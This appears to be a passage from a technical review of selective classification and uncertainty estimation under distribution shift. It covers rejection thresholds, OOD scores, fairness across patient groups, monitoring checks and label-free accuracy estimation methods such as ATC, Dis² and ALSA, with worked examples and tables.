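|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 74 of 80 (92.5%) | 87.5% | 70 of 70 (100%) |
| Children | 16 of 20 (80%) | 50% | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The two groups add up to the totals in the first row of the previous table. Rejection removes every error for adults, but for children it halves coverage without changing accuracy, so the accuracy gap between the groups grows from 12.5 to 20 points.

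### Where the gap to the best curve comes from

Rabanser and Papernot asked why real classifiers fall short of the best possible curve, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. They name five sources of the gap:

- noise, meaning labels that even an ideal classifier could not predict
- avoidable errors, which a better classifier would not make
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs
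- sampling error from a finite test set
- practical problems, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift

Ranking error is the part of the gap that a better score can remove. In the earlier example with equal numbers of clear and blurred images, the best curve reached 100% accuracy at 50% coverage, but no score could do better than 90%. A score that accepts 40 clear images (90% right) and 10 blurred ones (30% right) gets 39 out of 50 right, or 78%, so ranking error accounts for 12 points of the 22-point gap. The other 10 points come from noise and avoidable errors, which no score can remove.

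Rabanser and Papernot's theorem bounds the gap by the sum of its sources, but the bound is loose. On the accepted inputs, noise and avoidable errors already add up to the whole selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. At full coverage, for instance, the gap is always zero, while the sum is at least the classifier's error rate. A user can use the list of sources to look for causes, but can't tell from the sum how much each one contributed.

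Their experiments varied some of the sources separately. In one, the language model Gemma 3 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The area between the best curve and the actual one was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller version, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random score has an expected area of −a ln a, where a is the accuracy, and this is never more than 0.37. On the noisiest questions, confidence was therefore not much better than the worst expected result for a random score.

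### Why temperature scaling does not close it

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T, usually chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on average. With two classes, this never changes the order of the inputs by confidence, so it can't change the coverage-accuracy curve. With more classes, two inputs can swap places, as A and B did in the earlier logit-gap example.

Rabanser and Papernot consider such swaps rare, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But the new order remains once T has passed that temperature, so many pairs could still swap. The logit gap's advantage over softmax confidence on EVA, described earlier, suggests that the scale of the logits can matter with 1,000 classes.

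In their own tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made confidence match accuracy much better but left the area between the curves almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced this area the most, because averaging changes the ranking. To check whether a ranking has room for improvement, they trained a small network to predict the classifier's errors from its features, using labelled images not used to train the classifier. This network barely improved on softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, but it did much better on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, so the features there contained information about errors that softmax confidence did not capture.

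The gap also grew under shift. Rabanser and Papernot tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-10C, which contains the same kind of photographs with 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. As the damage got worse, the curve fell further below the best possible one. The gap widened on Camelyon17 too, where the classifier detects cancer in tissue scans from a hospital that supplied no training data.

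A wider gap from the best curve at a given coverage doesn't prove that the score ranks errors worse on damaged images, even though the best curve already allows for the classifier's lower accuracy on them. For a random score, the expected area between its curve and the best curve is −a ln a, where a is the classifier's accuracy. That area is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%, although the score ranks errors equally badly in both cases. A user should therefore compare failure AUROC as well.

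### Confident errors on satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measure a similar decline. They fitted a simple classifier to the features of each of 16 image encoders, most of them trained on either satellite images or ordinary photographs. They added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur, at five levels of severity, to four collections of satellite and aerial images, and used softmax confidence to decide which predictions to reject.

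On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. As the corruption got worse, the gain fell to about zero. It became slightly negative for one encoder under clouds and three under sensor noise, so in those cases the rejected predictions were right more often than the accepted ones.

Part of this decline was unavoidable, because a less accurate classifier gives fewer correct answers to accept. The table shows averages over the encoders for the cloud test. The third and fifth columns are approximate because they are calculated from the average accuracy.

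| Clouds | Accuracy | Most that rejecting 10% could add | Area between the curves | Area for a random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Severity 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Severity 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The area was about a quarter of the random level without clouds, half at severity 3 and 70% at severity 5. Confidence therefore did get worse at ranking errors, beyond the effect of lower accuracy. Temperature scaling with clean images did not help here either. For encoders trained on satellite images, the average difference between confidence and accuracy at severity 3 was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

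Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing rejection on the features instead of confidence, but they did not test whether this ranks errors better. Feature-based rejection may be difficult with the satellite encoders, because a distance score can detect only changes in the features. Under corruption, these encoders' features changed less than those of the other encoders, although their accuracy fell about as much.

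All the corruptions were simulated. At the highest severity, clouds covered the whole image, so some images may no longer have shown enough to identify the right class. The encoders also stayed fixed, and training them further on the task might change the result.

### Old thresholds at new hospitals

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026) tests real changes of hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each on whether an X-ray showed one of 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they reported were false alarms, depending on the network and site.

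The threshold for reporting a finding was set on NIH data and often failed elsewhere. At Stanford, one network detected 0.8% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases, compared with 42.4% at the NIH, but it still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it 83% of the time. As in the last row of the opening table, the ranking was useful but the cutoff was in the wrong place, although this cutoff was for reporting findings rather than rejecting inputs. For some other findings, the old threshold detected more cases than it had at the NIH. The study recommends choosing new thresholds on labelled X-rays from the new hospital before using the classifier there.

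Confidence, measured as the distance between the network's output and the reporting threshold, still predicted errors modestly. For reported findings, its failure AUROC was between 61% and 69% at every site. Keeping only the more confident half of these findings lowered the share of false alarms by 6 to 14 points, for example from 56.6% to 42.1% for one network in Hanoi.

The main question was whether a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the decision, could improve on this. The researchers scored each heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. For the same network, this score had a failure AUROC of 48.4% at the NIH, slightly worse than guessing, and 61.8% in Hanoi. They combined it with two confidence signals using weights fitted on NIH data, so a concentrated heatmap counted as a slight sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated heatmaps more often went with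 correct answers, so including the heatmap score lowered the combination's failure AUROC by 2.3 points.

Much of this reversal came from the mix of findings. Within a single finding, the median failure AUROC of the heatmap score was close to chance at both sites (51% and 53%). When all findings are pooled, a score can look informative just because findings with concentrated heatmaps happen to have fewer false alarms. A different mix of patients can then reverse the relation.

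Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some apparent false alarms there may be correct. Some findings were also rare at the new hospitals (Stanford had only 10 lung lesions), so the figures for individual findings are imprecise.

### Harmful shifts that barely change the score

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five code models in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*. On one set of Python programs, a change in syntactic structure lowered classification accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 points. None of the nine OOD scores they applied, including softmax confidence, energy, ViM and two distance scores, reached an OOD AUROC of 59%. On another set of Python programs, the same type of shift raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

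A low OOD AUROC means that the scores hardly changed, though they may still rank errors well. If the old and new scores follow bell curves of the same width and the OOD AUROC is 59%, a threshold that accepts 95% of the old programs will accept about 91% of the new ones. Someone watching only coverage would see a four-point drop and could easily miss a 15-point drop in accuracy.

Detection can also depend on features that have little to do with errors. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 OOD methods on classifiers trained to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs with ink marks or colour charts next to the lesion. Most methods detected these objects better when their colour resembled the lesion's. With Mahalanobis distance, the OOD AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

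Inks that were hard to detect still lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell by 20 points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. Across ink colours, the correlation between the drop in accuracy and the OOD AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was only 0.39. An OOD score may therefore reject images with one colour of ink and accept images with another that causes more errors.

To rule out other differences between the photographs, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts and found the same pattern for most methods. On the original photographs, the OOD AUROC of methods that use hidden features fell by an average of 7.1 points when the chart's colour was unlike the lesion's, compared with 1.5 points for methods based on the network's output. This may be because colour changes mostly affected feature directions that already vary a lot in training images, which Mahalanobis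 distance gives little weight. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the difference for several methods, but finding those directions required example images with the coloured objects.

### When rejection widens the gap between groups

A single rejection threshold can affect groups very differently. Jones and colleagues (2021) found that rejection can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the classifier rejected more inputs.

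This can happen when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose it has learned that a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, is a sign of a collapsed lung. Among 100 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, it gives 60 wrong answers, most of them with high confidence, and 40 right answers with less confidence. If rejecting the least confident half removes 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, only 10 of the remaining 50 answers are right. Accuracy for these patients falls from 40% to 20%. If they are a small part of all patients, overall accuracy can still go up.

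Jones and colleagues also trained classifiers to be about equally accurate across groups before rejection, and rejection then helped every group. Choosing a separate threshold for each group is a weaker remedy, because no threshold helps when the most confident answers are the wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the gap to the best curve separately for each sensitive group and documenting what happens to rejected cases. Rejection can do harm if it means a long wait for a specialist, and an institution could also claim uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it doesn't want to serve.

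### Checks for a classifier in use

| Check | Labels needed | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and score distribution | None | A collapse in coverage | Errors with low scores |
| Random sample of accepted inputs | Yes | A drop in selective accuracy | Correct predictions lost to rejection |
| Random sample of rejected inputs | Yes | Correct predictions lost to rejection | Errors among accepted inputs |
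| Accuracy by score band | Yes | Whether a stricter threshold would help | Differences between groups |
| Coverage by group | Group membership only | Uneven rejection | Uneven accuracy |
| Accuracy by group | Yes, plus group membership | Uneven accuracy | Groups that nobody recorded |

Coverage is the easiest thing to monitor. If the true coverage is 95%, the coverage measured on a batch of 400 inputs will usually be within about two points of that, so a fall to 85% would stand out. It also helps to plot the whole distribution of scores, which can change on one side of the threshold without affecting coverage. When coverage falls, you need labels to tell whether the classifier is making more errors, in which case rejecting more inputs is correct, or the score is responding to a harmless change in the inputs.

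A more direct way to detect a shift without labels is to train a model to separate new inputs from old ones. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a set of known old images and an unlabelled mixture of old and new ones. The method first picks the images in the mixture nearest to the old ones and those furthest from them, then extends both sets step by step. This can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

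When a person handles every rejected input, only the rejected inputs get labels as part of the normal work, so any extra labelling should go mainly to accepted ones. Even a small sample can reveal a large rise in errors. Suppose the error rate on accepted inputs used to be 2.5%, and the user labels 50 of them at random and investigates if four or more are wrong. If the error rate hasn't changed, the user will still find four or more errors about 4% of the time. If it has risen to 15%, as in the last row of the opening table, the check will detect the rise about 95% of the time. It would detect a rise to 5% only about a quarter of the time, so smaller changes need larger samples.

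If the check finds a problem, the user can choose a fix by looking at accuracy in each score band. In the opening table, selective accuracy falls both when errors get low scores and when errors become more common at the same score. In the first case, the error rate is 25% in every band, so the user needs a different score or a better classifier. In the second, the error rates are 0%, 30% and 80% across the three bands, so a stricter threshold would work. Labelling 50 inputs per band is enough to distinguish these patterns, although an observed rate of 30% could be off by about 13 points. To get an overall figure from this sample, the user must weight each band by its share of all inputs.

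If children make up 5% of the patients, a random sample of 400 scans will contain only about 20 from children, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. Labeling a fixed number of accepted scans from each patient group works better. In the X-ray study, each finding would also need a separate check, because the old threshold missed nearly all edema at Stanford while detecting more cases of some other findings than before.

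## Estimating accuracy for a whole dataset instead of for each input

The checks in the previous section require labels to detect an increase in errors. A user without labels can still estimate the classifier's accuracy on a whole batch of inputs. This is called dataset-level accuracy estimation. It gives a single figure, such as 78%, which may be enough to decide whether to keep using the classifier.

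### Predicting the error rate from an average score

Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, showed how to use OOD scores for this. They describe an outdoor surveillance camera whose images get worse as it ages. A monitoring program could estimate the classifier's error rate on each new batch of images and raise an alarm if the estimate exceeds a limit. The method works as follows:

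1. Take labelled images that the classifier did not see in training, and make many damaged copies of the set, each with one kind of damage (such as noise, blur or fog) at one strength.
2. For each copy, compute the average OOD score and the classifier's actual error rate.
3. Fit a function g that predicts the error rate from the average score.
4. For a new batch of n unlabelled images, compute the average score and apply g:

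estimated error rate = g([s(x_1) + … + s(x_n)] / n)

Suppose the score is negative softmax confidence, and two sets of damaged images have average scores of −0.85 and −0.70 and error rates of 18% and 35%. If g is the straight line through these two points, it gives an error rate of 26% for a new batch with an average score of −0.78. Treating the average confidence of 78% as the accuracy would give an error rate of 22%. g therefore also corrects for overconfidence, provided that the network is about as overconfident on the new images as on the damaged ones.

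For their ImageNet test, Techapanurak and Okatani used 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. They fitted g on six kinds and tested it on the other 13, which gave 65 test sets, and repeated this 20 times, splitting the kinds differently each time. They also tested a real change of image source with Office-31, a collection of pictures of 31 kinds of office object. They trained the classifier on Amazon product photos, fitted g on damaged versions of such photos, and tested it on batches of 50 pictures from a webcam or a digital camera. The table gives the estimates' mean absolute error in percentage points for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

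| Score | Damaged ImageNet | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Softmax confidence | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Proxy A-distance | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 15.1 | 7.9 |

The cosine score measures how closely the direction of an image's features matches the direction the network has learned for a class. It requires a different last layer, and the ImageNet classifier with this layer was about two points less accurate than the standard one. Proxy A-distance measures how well a separate classifier can tell the new images from the old ones, rather than averaging individual scores.

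### Why a good detector of shift can predict accuracy badly

Mahalanobis distance had the largest error on damaged ImageNet images, but it detected irrelevant images very well. Techapanurak and Okatani took classifiers for dogs, plants, food, birds and cars and tested each one on images from the others' datasets. With pretrained networks, Mahalanobis distance had an OOD AUROC of at least 92.8% in all 20 combinations, while softmax confidence fell to 54.3% in one.

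Detecting a shift only requires the score to change, while predicting accuracy requires it to change more for shifts that cause more errors. Suppose brightening a set of photos and blurring them both raise the average distance to 40, but the error rate is 10% on the bright photos and 50% on the blurred ones. The function g can return only one error rate for an average of 40. If it returns 30%, it is off by 20 points for both sets. Proxy A-distance has the same weakness, because a classifier trained to distinguish bright photos from normal ones may separate them perfectly even if the brightness doesn't raise the error rate.

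The good result for Mahalanobis distance on Office-31 seems to be a coincidence, as Techapanurak and Okatani argue, because sets with similar average distances had very different error rates. With networks trained from scratch, the method's estimation error on the same task was 18.8 points.

The Office-31 results also look less impressive when compared with simply assuming that accuracy stayed the same as on Amazon. On the full webcam and camera sets, the estimates from softmax confidence were off by 10.0 points on average, compared with about 12.4 for assuming no change. The cosine score improved more on this baseline, with an error of 7.5 points compared with 16.8.

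Larger batches reduced the error only a little. With the cosine score, it was 9.5 points for batches of 30, 8.5 for 50 and 7.9 for 100, so most of the remaining error didn't come from small samples. One likely cause is that a change of camera affects the score and the error rate differently than artificial damage does.

### Estimates from softmax confidence

Several later methods use only the classifier's outputs and, for some, labelled ID inputs, so they don't need damaged copies. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the main ones. Here, p(x) denotes the softmax confidence of input x.

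- Average confidence: estimated accuracy = average of p(x) over the new inputs
- Difference of confidences: estimated accuracy = ID accuracy − (average p(x) on ID inputs − average p(x) on new inputs)
- Average thresholded confidence (ATC): estimated accuracy = share of new inputs with p(x) > t

Garg and colleagues introduced Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) in 2022. The user picks a confidence threshold t so that the share of labelled in-distribution inputs with confidence above t equals the classifier's accuracy on those inputs.

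Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of ID inputs with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence on a new batch is 85%. Average confidence estimates the accuracy on the new batch as 85%. The difference of confidences gives 90 − (95 − 85) = 80%, because it assumes the classifier is still overconfident by five points. If 90% of ID inputs and 72% of new inputs have a confidence above 0.7, ATC gives 72%.

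An ATC estimate is the coverage of a softmax threshold, meaning the share of new inputs that the threshold accepts. The user sets the threshold so that the share of ID inputs it accepts equals the classifier's accuracy on those inputs. A user who already monitors coverage can therefore get the ATC estimate without extra computation.

It also means that earlier coverage figures provide a rough test of ATC. On the camera-trap photos of TerraIncognita, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ID photos accepted a median of 85% of the new ones. For a classifier with 95% ID accuracy, ATC would therefore estimate an accuracy of 85% on the new photos. But median accuracy on the accepted photos was 38 points below ID accuracy, and rejection had raised accuracy by a median of 4 points, which implies a true accuracy of about 53% on all the new photos. These medians may come from different experiments,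 but the error of roughly 30 points is too large for that to explain.

### Using the mix of predicted classes

Under a large shift, a network may confidently assign nearly every input to one of a few classes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why average confidence then tends to overestimate accuracy. Suppose a network labels eight of ten scans "healthy" and two "tumour", each with 90% confidence. The average confidence implies a 10% error rate. If five of the scans show a tumour, at least three labels are wrong, so the true error rate is at least 30%.

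Optimal transport takes this into account. It pairs each prediction with a label, using labels in the same proportions as in the training data. It chooses the pairs that minimize the average of one minus the probability that the network gives to the paired label, and this average is the estimated error rate. If both labels are equally common in the training data, seven predictions are paired with their own label and contribute 0.1 each, and three "healthy" predictions have to be paired with a "tumour" label and contribute 0.9 each. The estimated error rate is (7 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9)/10, or 34%.

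If only two in ten scans at the new hospital really show a tumour, this correction is a mistake, and 10% may have been right. Zang and colleagues assume that the class proportions stay roughly the same and that performance falls mainly because the background echoes change.

A related measure is the nuclear norm, which is high when the predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. Put the softmax probabilities of n inputs and K classes in a matrix P with one row per input. The measure is the sum of the matrix's singular values, divided by its largest possible value:

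(sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, K) × n)

For example, a network could classify four inputs into two classes with 100% confidence in every prediction. If it assigns two inputs to each class, both singular values are √2 and the measure is 1. If it assigns all four to one class, the only nonzero singular value is 2 and the measure falls to 0.71, although average confidence is still 100%.

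Deng and colleagues tested 12 such measures on small photographs, pictures of birds and two kinds of damaged ImageNet images. They scored each measure by R², which is 1 if a straight line predicts accuracy perfectly from the measure. The average R² was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for ATC, 0.86 for average confidence and 0.80 for average energy, the lowest of the 12. For ConvNeXt on one set of damaged ImageNet images, R² was only 0.41 for ATC but 0.97 for the nuclear norm.

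A high R² doesn't by itself give an accuracy estimate, because the user still has to fit the line on labelled shifted data, as in the method of Techapanurak and Okatani. The nuclear norm also became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one, while average confidence did not. In cancer screening, for example, tumours are rare, so an accurate classifier should predict "no tumour" for most inputs.

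### Agreement with another model

Another approach is to train two networks separately and use the share of inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error rate:

estimated error rate = (number of inputs with f_1(x) ≠ f_2(x)) / n

Suppose that 80% of separately trained networks label a certain kind of blurred picture "cat" and 20% label it "dog", and that 80% of these pictures show cats and the rest show dogs. Two networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A single network's error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The two rates match because the true labels are split in the same proportions as the networks' answers. If every network labels foxes as dogs, the networks never disagree about foxes and the estimate misses these errors. Zang and colleagues warn that networks with the same design and training data are likely to share errors in this way.

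A model with very different training may make different errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, therefore use an image-text model such as CLIP as a second opinion. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

1. Classify the new images with CLIP, and rescale its outputs so that its probabilities are as close as possible to the classifier's.
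2. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one, and add up the products. The sum is high when the classifier is confident and CLIP agrees.
4. Set a threshold on this sum as in ATC, using labelled ID images, and count the share of new images below it.

The table gives the mean absolute error over 18 tests, in percentage points.

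| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 6.7 |
| ATC | 8.5 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| Disagreement between two networks | 14.9 |

FRAP's lead over the transport method is small, and its error varied a lot between datasets. On newly collected photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, its error was 2.1 points, and no other existing method got below 7.0. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the difference of confidences.

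CLIP may contribute less than the design suggests. When Li and colleagues replaced its output with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an error of 10.3 points.

### Bounds from a worst-case critic

An estimate that is too high can be more dangerous than one that is too low, so some methods try to give a limit on the error rate instead of a best guess. Disagreement discrepancy, or Dis², which Rosenfeld and Garg proposed in 2023, trains a second classifier called a critic. The critic learns to agree with the original classifier on old inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The bound is:

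error on new data ≤ error on old data + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) + sampling term

Suppose the classifier gets 5% of old inputs wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 22% of new ones. The bound is 25% plus the sampling term. For n_old and n_new inputs and a failure probability δ, that term is:

√[(n_old + 4 × n_new) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_old × n_new)]

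With 5,000 old inputs, 5,000 new ones and δ = 1%, it adds 4.8 points. With only 100 new inputs, it adds 15.8 points, so the method is of little use for small batches.

The bound assumes that if the critic can't disagree with the classifier on many new inputs while still agreeing with it on the old ones, then the true labels don't differ from the classifier's answers on many new inputs either.

The critic is trained to agree with the classifier on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. Where old and new inputs look alike, it has to compromise, which makes it more pessimistic than necessary. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) addresses this by training another model to tell new inputs from old ones, and weighting the disagreement on each new input by the probability that it is new. New inputs that resemble the old data then have little influence. This adds the assumption that, in the region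 of overlap, the classifier makes no more errors on new data than on old.

The table gives results for networks that were not trained to make old and new features look alike. The last column is the share of cases in which true accuracy was at least as high as the estimate.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Estimate not too high |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% |
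| Dis² | 15.3 points | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% |

ATC's estimates were closest on average, but they overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases. The two bounds were further off and nearly always underestimated it. ODD's average error was about three points lower than that of Dis², but its bound failed in 7% of cases, even though Mishra and Liu had set δ to 1%. The bound failed in 27% of cases for networks whose training made old and new features look alike, because the features then overlap even when the classifier does badly on the new inputs.

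### An estimate built from individual probabilities

Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, estimate the probability of a correct answer for each input and then average these probabilities over the dataset. ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of labelled ID inputs. Each anchor j has a position a_j, a strength q_j and a decay rate v_j. A positive strength raises the estimated probability for nearby inputs and a negative one lowers it:

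P(correct) = sigmoid(sum over j of q_j × exp(−v_j² × d_j²))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and d_j is one minus the cosine of the angle between the input's logits and a_j. ALSA learns all the anchors' values from ID inputs labelled by whether the classifier was right. If no anchor has much influence on an input, ALSA sets the probability to 1/K, the chance of a correct random guess among K classes.

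ALSA can treat the same confidence differently for different classes. On one set of bird photographs, confident errors were more common for one of the two classes, a difference that a single softmax threshold can't account for. However, ALSA uses only the direction of the logits, so it gives (4, 2, 0) and (8, 4, 0) the same probability, although their softmax confidences are 0.87 and 0.98.

The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points on five of the tests.

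| Test data | Average confidence | ATC | Optimal transport | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of CIFAR-10 classes | 4.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| New photographs of ImageNet classes | 3.6 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 images | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Digits on photographic backgrounds | 13.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office-31 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

ATC did very well on new photographs in a familiar style and failed completely on Office-31. ALSA was less accurate than ATC on two of the easier tests, but its error stayed below 10 points on all the image and text data. A user who can't tell how large the shift is may prefer ALSA to a method that is usually more accurate but sometimes off by 40 points.

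### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose two hospitals run a classifier on the same 1,000 scans but define the disease differently. The classifier's answers match 90% of the labels at one hospital and 50% at the other. Its features, logits and confidence are the same at both, and so is its agreement with any other model. Any method that uses only the scans must therefore give both hospitals the same accuracy estimate. An estimate of 70% is off by 20 points at each hospital, and any other estimate is further off at one of them.

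One can rule this out by assuming, as reweighting does, that an input has the same probability of each label in both domains. Zang and colleagues note that average confidence and ATC depend on this assumption and that real radar data may violate it. Even when it holds, the labelled data contain no direct evidence about how often the classifier is right on new scans that look unlike any labelled ones, so each method makes a further assumption.

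| Method | What must hold on the new data |
|---|---|
| Regression on an average score | Score and errors are related as in the labelled shifted sets |
| Average confidence | Average confidence equals accuracy |
| Difference of confidences | Overconfidence is the same as on ID data |
| ATC | The share of inputs below the threshold equals the error rate |
| Optimal transport | The class proportions are known |
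| Disagreement between networks | The networks rarely share errors |
| Dis² and ODD | The true labels are no worse than the critic |

A user often knows something about these conditions. For example, a hospital may know from its records that tumours are about as common as at the old hospital, which supports using optimal transport. But it may have no way to check whether the network has become more overconfident.

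### Two batches with 20 errors each

A method can estimate a batch's accuracy well without ranking its inputs well by their chance of error, and vice versa. Suppose two batches each have 100 inputs and 20 errors. In batch A, a method gives every input a 20% probability of error, so it correctly predicts 20 errors but can't rank the inputs. In batch B, it gives 1% to each of the 80 right answers and 21% to each of the 20 wrong ones, so it ranks every wrong answer as riskier than every right one but predicts only 5 errors.

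| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Actual error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Failure AUROC | 50% | 100% |
| Errors left after rejecting 20 inputs | 16 on average | 0 |

For batch A, the estimate is exact, but the method doesn't distinguish between the inputs. The user therefore has to reject 20 of them at random, and the expected accuracy on the rest is still 80%. For batch B, the estimate is 15 points too low, but rejecting 20% of the inputs leaves no errors.

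Multiplying all the probabilities in batch B by four would raise the estimated error rate to 20% without changing the order of the inputs. Techapanurak and Okatani's regression can learn such a correction if the labelled shifted sets show the same bias. No such correction can help with batch A, because any function of the score would still give all 100 inputs the same value.

Mean absolute error for batch estimates measures how accurate a score's average is, while failure AUROC measures how well the score ranks errors, so good performance on one is not evidence of good performance on the other. ALSA's individual probabilities could be used both to estimate batch accuracy and to rank errors, but its published comparison evaluates only their averages. Anyone who wants to use them to reject inputs would need to measure their failure AUROC first.

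### What each level needs and what it is good for

| | One input at a time | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed for a result | 1 | Dozens to thousands |
| Labelled data | None for some scores, but needed to check the ranking or set an accuracy target | ID inputs for most methods, plus labelled shifted sets for regression |
| What must stay stable | The order of inputs by error risk, and the error rate at each score if the threshold has an accuracy target | The relation between the average and the error rate |
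| Decision | Answer, or defer to a person | Keep, retrain or withdraw the classifier |

In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write that the purpose of evaluating models under distribution shift is to decide whether and where to use them. They mention rare diseases, for which there may be too little data to train a better model. An accuracy estimate for the whole dataset helps in deciding whether to use a model, while a competence region helps in deciding where to use it.

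Another dataset-level decision is which of several classifiers to install. Deng and colleagues ranked 45 networks on tissue scans from a new hospital without using labels. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for ATC, so choosing a network by ATC would have been little better than choosing at random.

Labelling a few inputs can estimate accuracy about as well as these methods do. If the true accuracy is 80%, labelling 25 randomly chosen inputs gives an estimate with a mean absolute error of about 6.4 points, roughly FRAP's average. Labelling about 70 reduces the error to 3.8 points, which matches the cosine score on damaged ImageNet. Unlike the label-free methods, random sampling requires no assumption about the shift. A hospital that can have an expert read 70 scans should do that before it withdraws a classifier.

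Label-free estimates make more sense when labels arrive slowly or when a user needs a new estimate every hour, and both can be true of radar. Zang and colleagues point out that uncooperative targets are hard to verify in real time, and that unnecessary retraining costs money and can add errors. They propose retraining only when the estimated performance has fallen substantially.

### Do individual scores give finer control?

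Müller and colleagues write that, compared with Techapanurak and Okatani's aggregate method, individual scores provide "finer control over the trade-off between coverage and accuracy". They cite their experiment with a threshold for a target accuracy as evidence, but that experiment did not include the aggregate method, so it can't show which approach gives more control.

The claim about coverage follows from the definitions. A user who has one accuracy estimate for a batch of 100 inputs must accept all of them or none, while a user who has a different score for each input can accept any number from 0 to 100.

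Controlling accuracy is harder, because the user also has to know how accurate the classifier is at each threshold in the new domain. In the cited experiment, thresholds learned from ID data often missed the accuracy target or accepted few images. Individual scores let the user choose how many inputs to accept, but the resulting accuracy is uncertain because the relation between score and error may have changed. Dataset-level estimates are uncertain for the same reason.

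The aggregate method can also be applied to parts of a dataset. A user with photos from 20 cameras can estimate accuracy for each camera and accept only the photos from cameras with higher estimates. This would still accept some photos the classifier gets wrong, but it could work better than individual scores if accuracy varies mostly between cameras. To compare the approaches fairly, one would have to apply both to labelled held-out domains and check how close each comes to a target accuracy at the same coverage.

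### Using both levels together

Overall accuracy limits what a threshold can achieve. With a for the accuracy on all inputs and c for the coverage, the best possible selective accuracy is min(1, a/c), as before. The worst possible one, with as many errors as possible among the accepted inputs, is:

worst accuracy at coverage c = max(0, 1 − (1 − a)/c)

If the estimated accuracy is low, the user can expect that even a perfect score would have to reject many inputs to remove all the errors. But even an exact estimate for the dataset doesn't determine selective accuracy, which can be anywhere from 71% to 100% when accuracy is 80% and coverage is 70%.

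To narrow the range, the user can estimate accuracy inside the accepted region. With a method such as ALSA, this means averaging the individual probabilities over the accepted inputs only:

estimated selective accuracy = average of P(correct) over inputs with s(x) ≤ α

For batch B, the 80 accepted inputs have an average error probability of 1% and an actual error rate of 0%. The estimate is off by one percentage point, compared with 15 for the whole batch.

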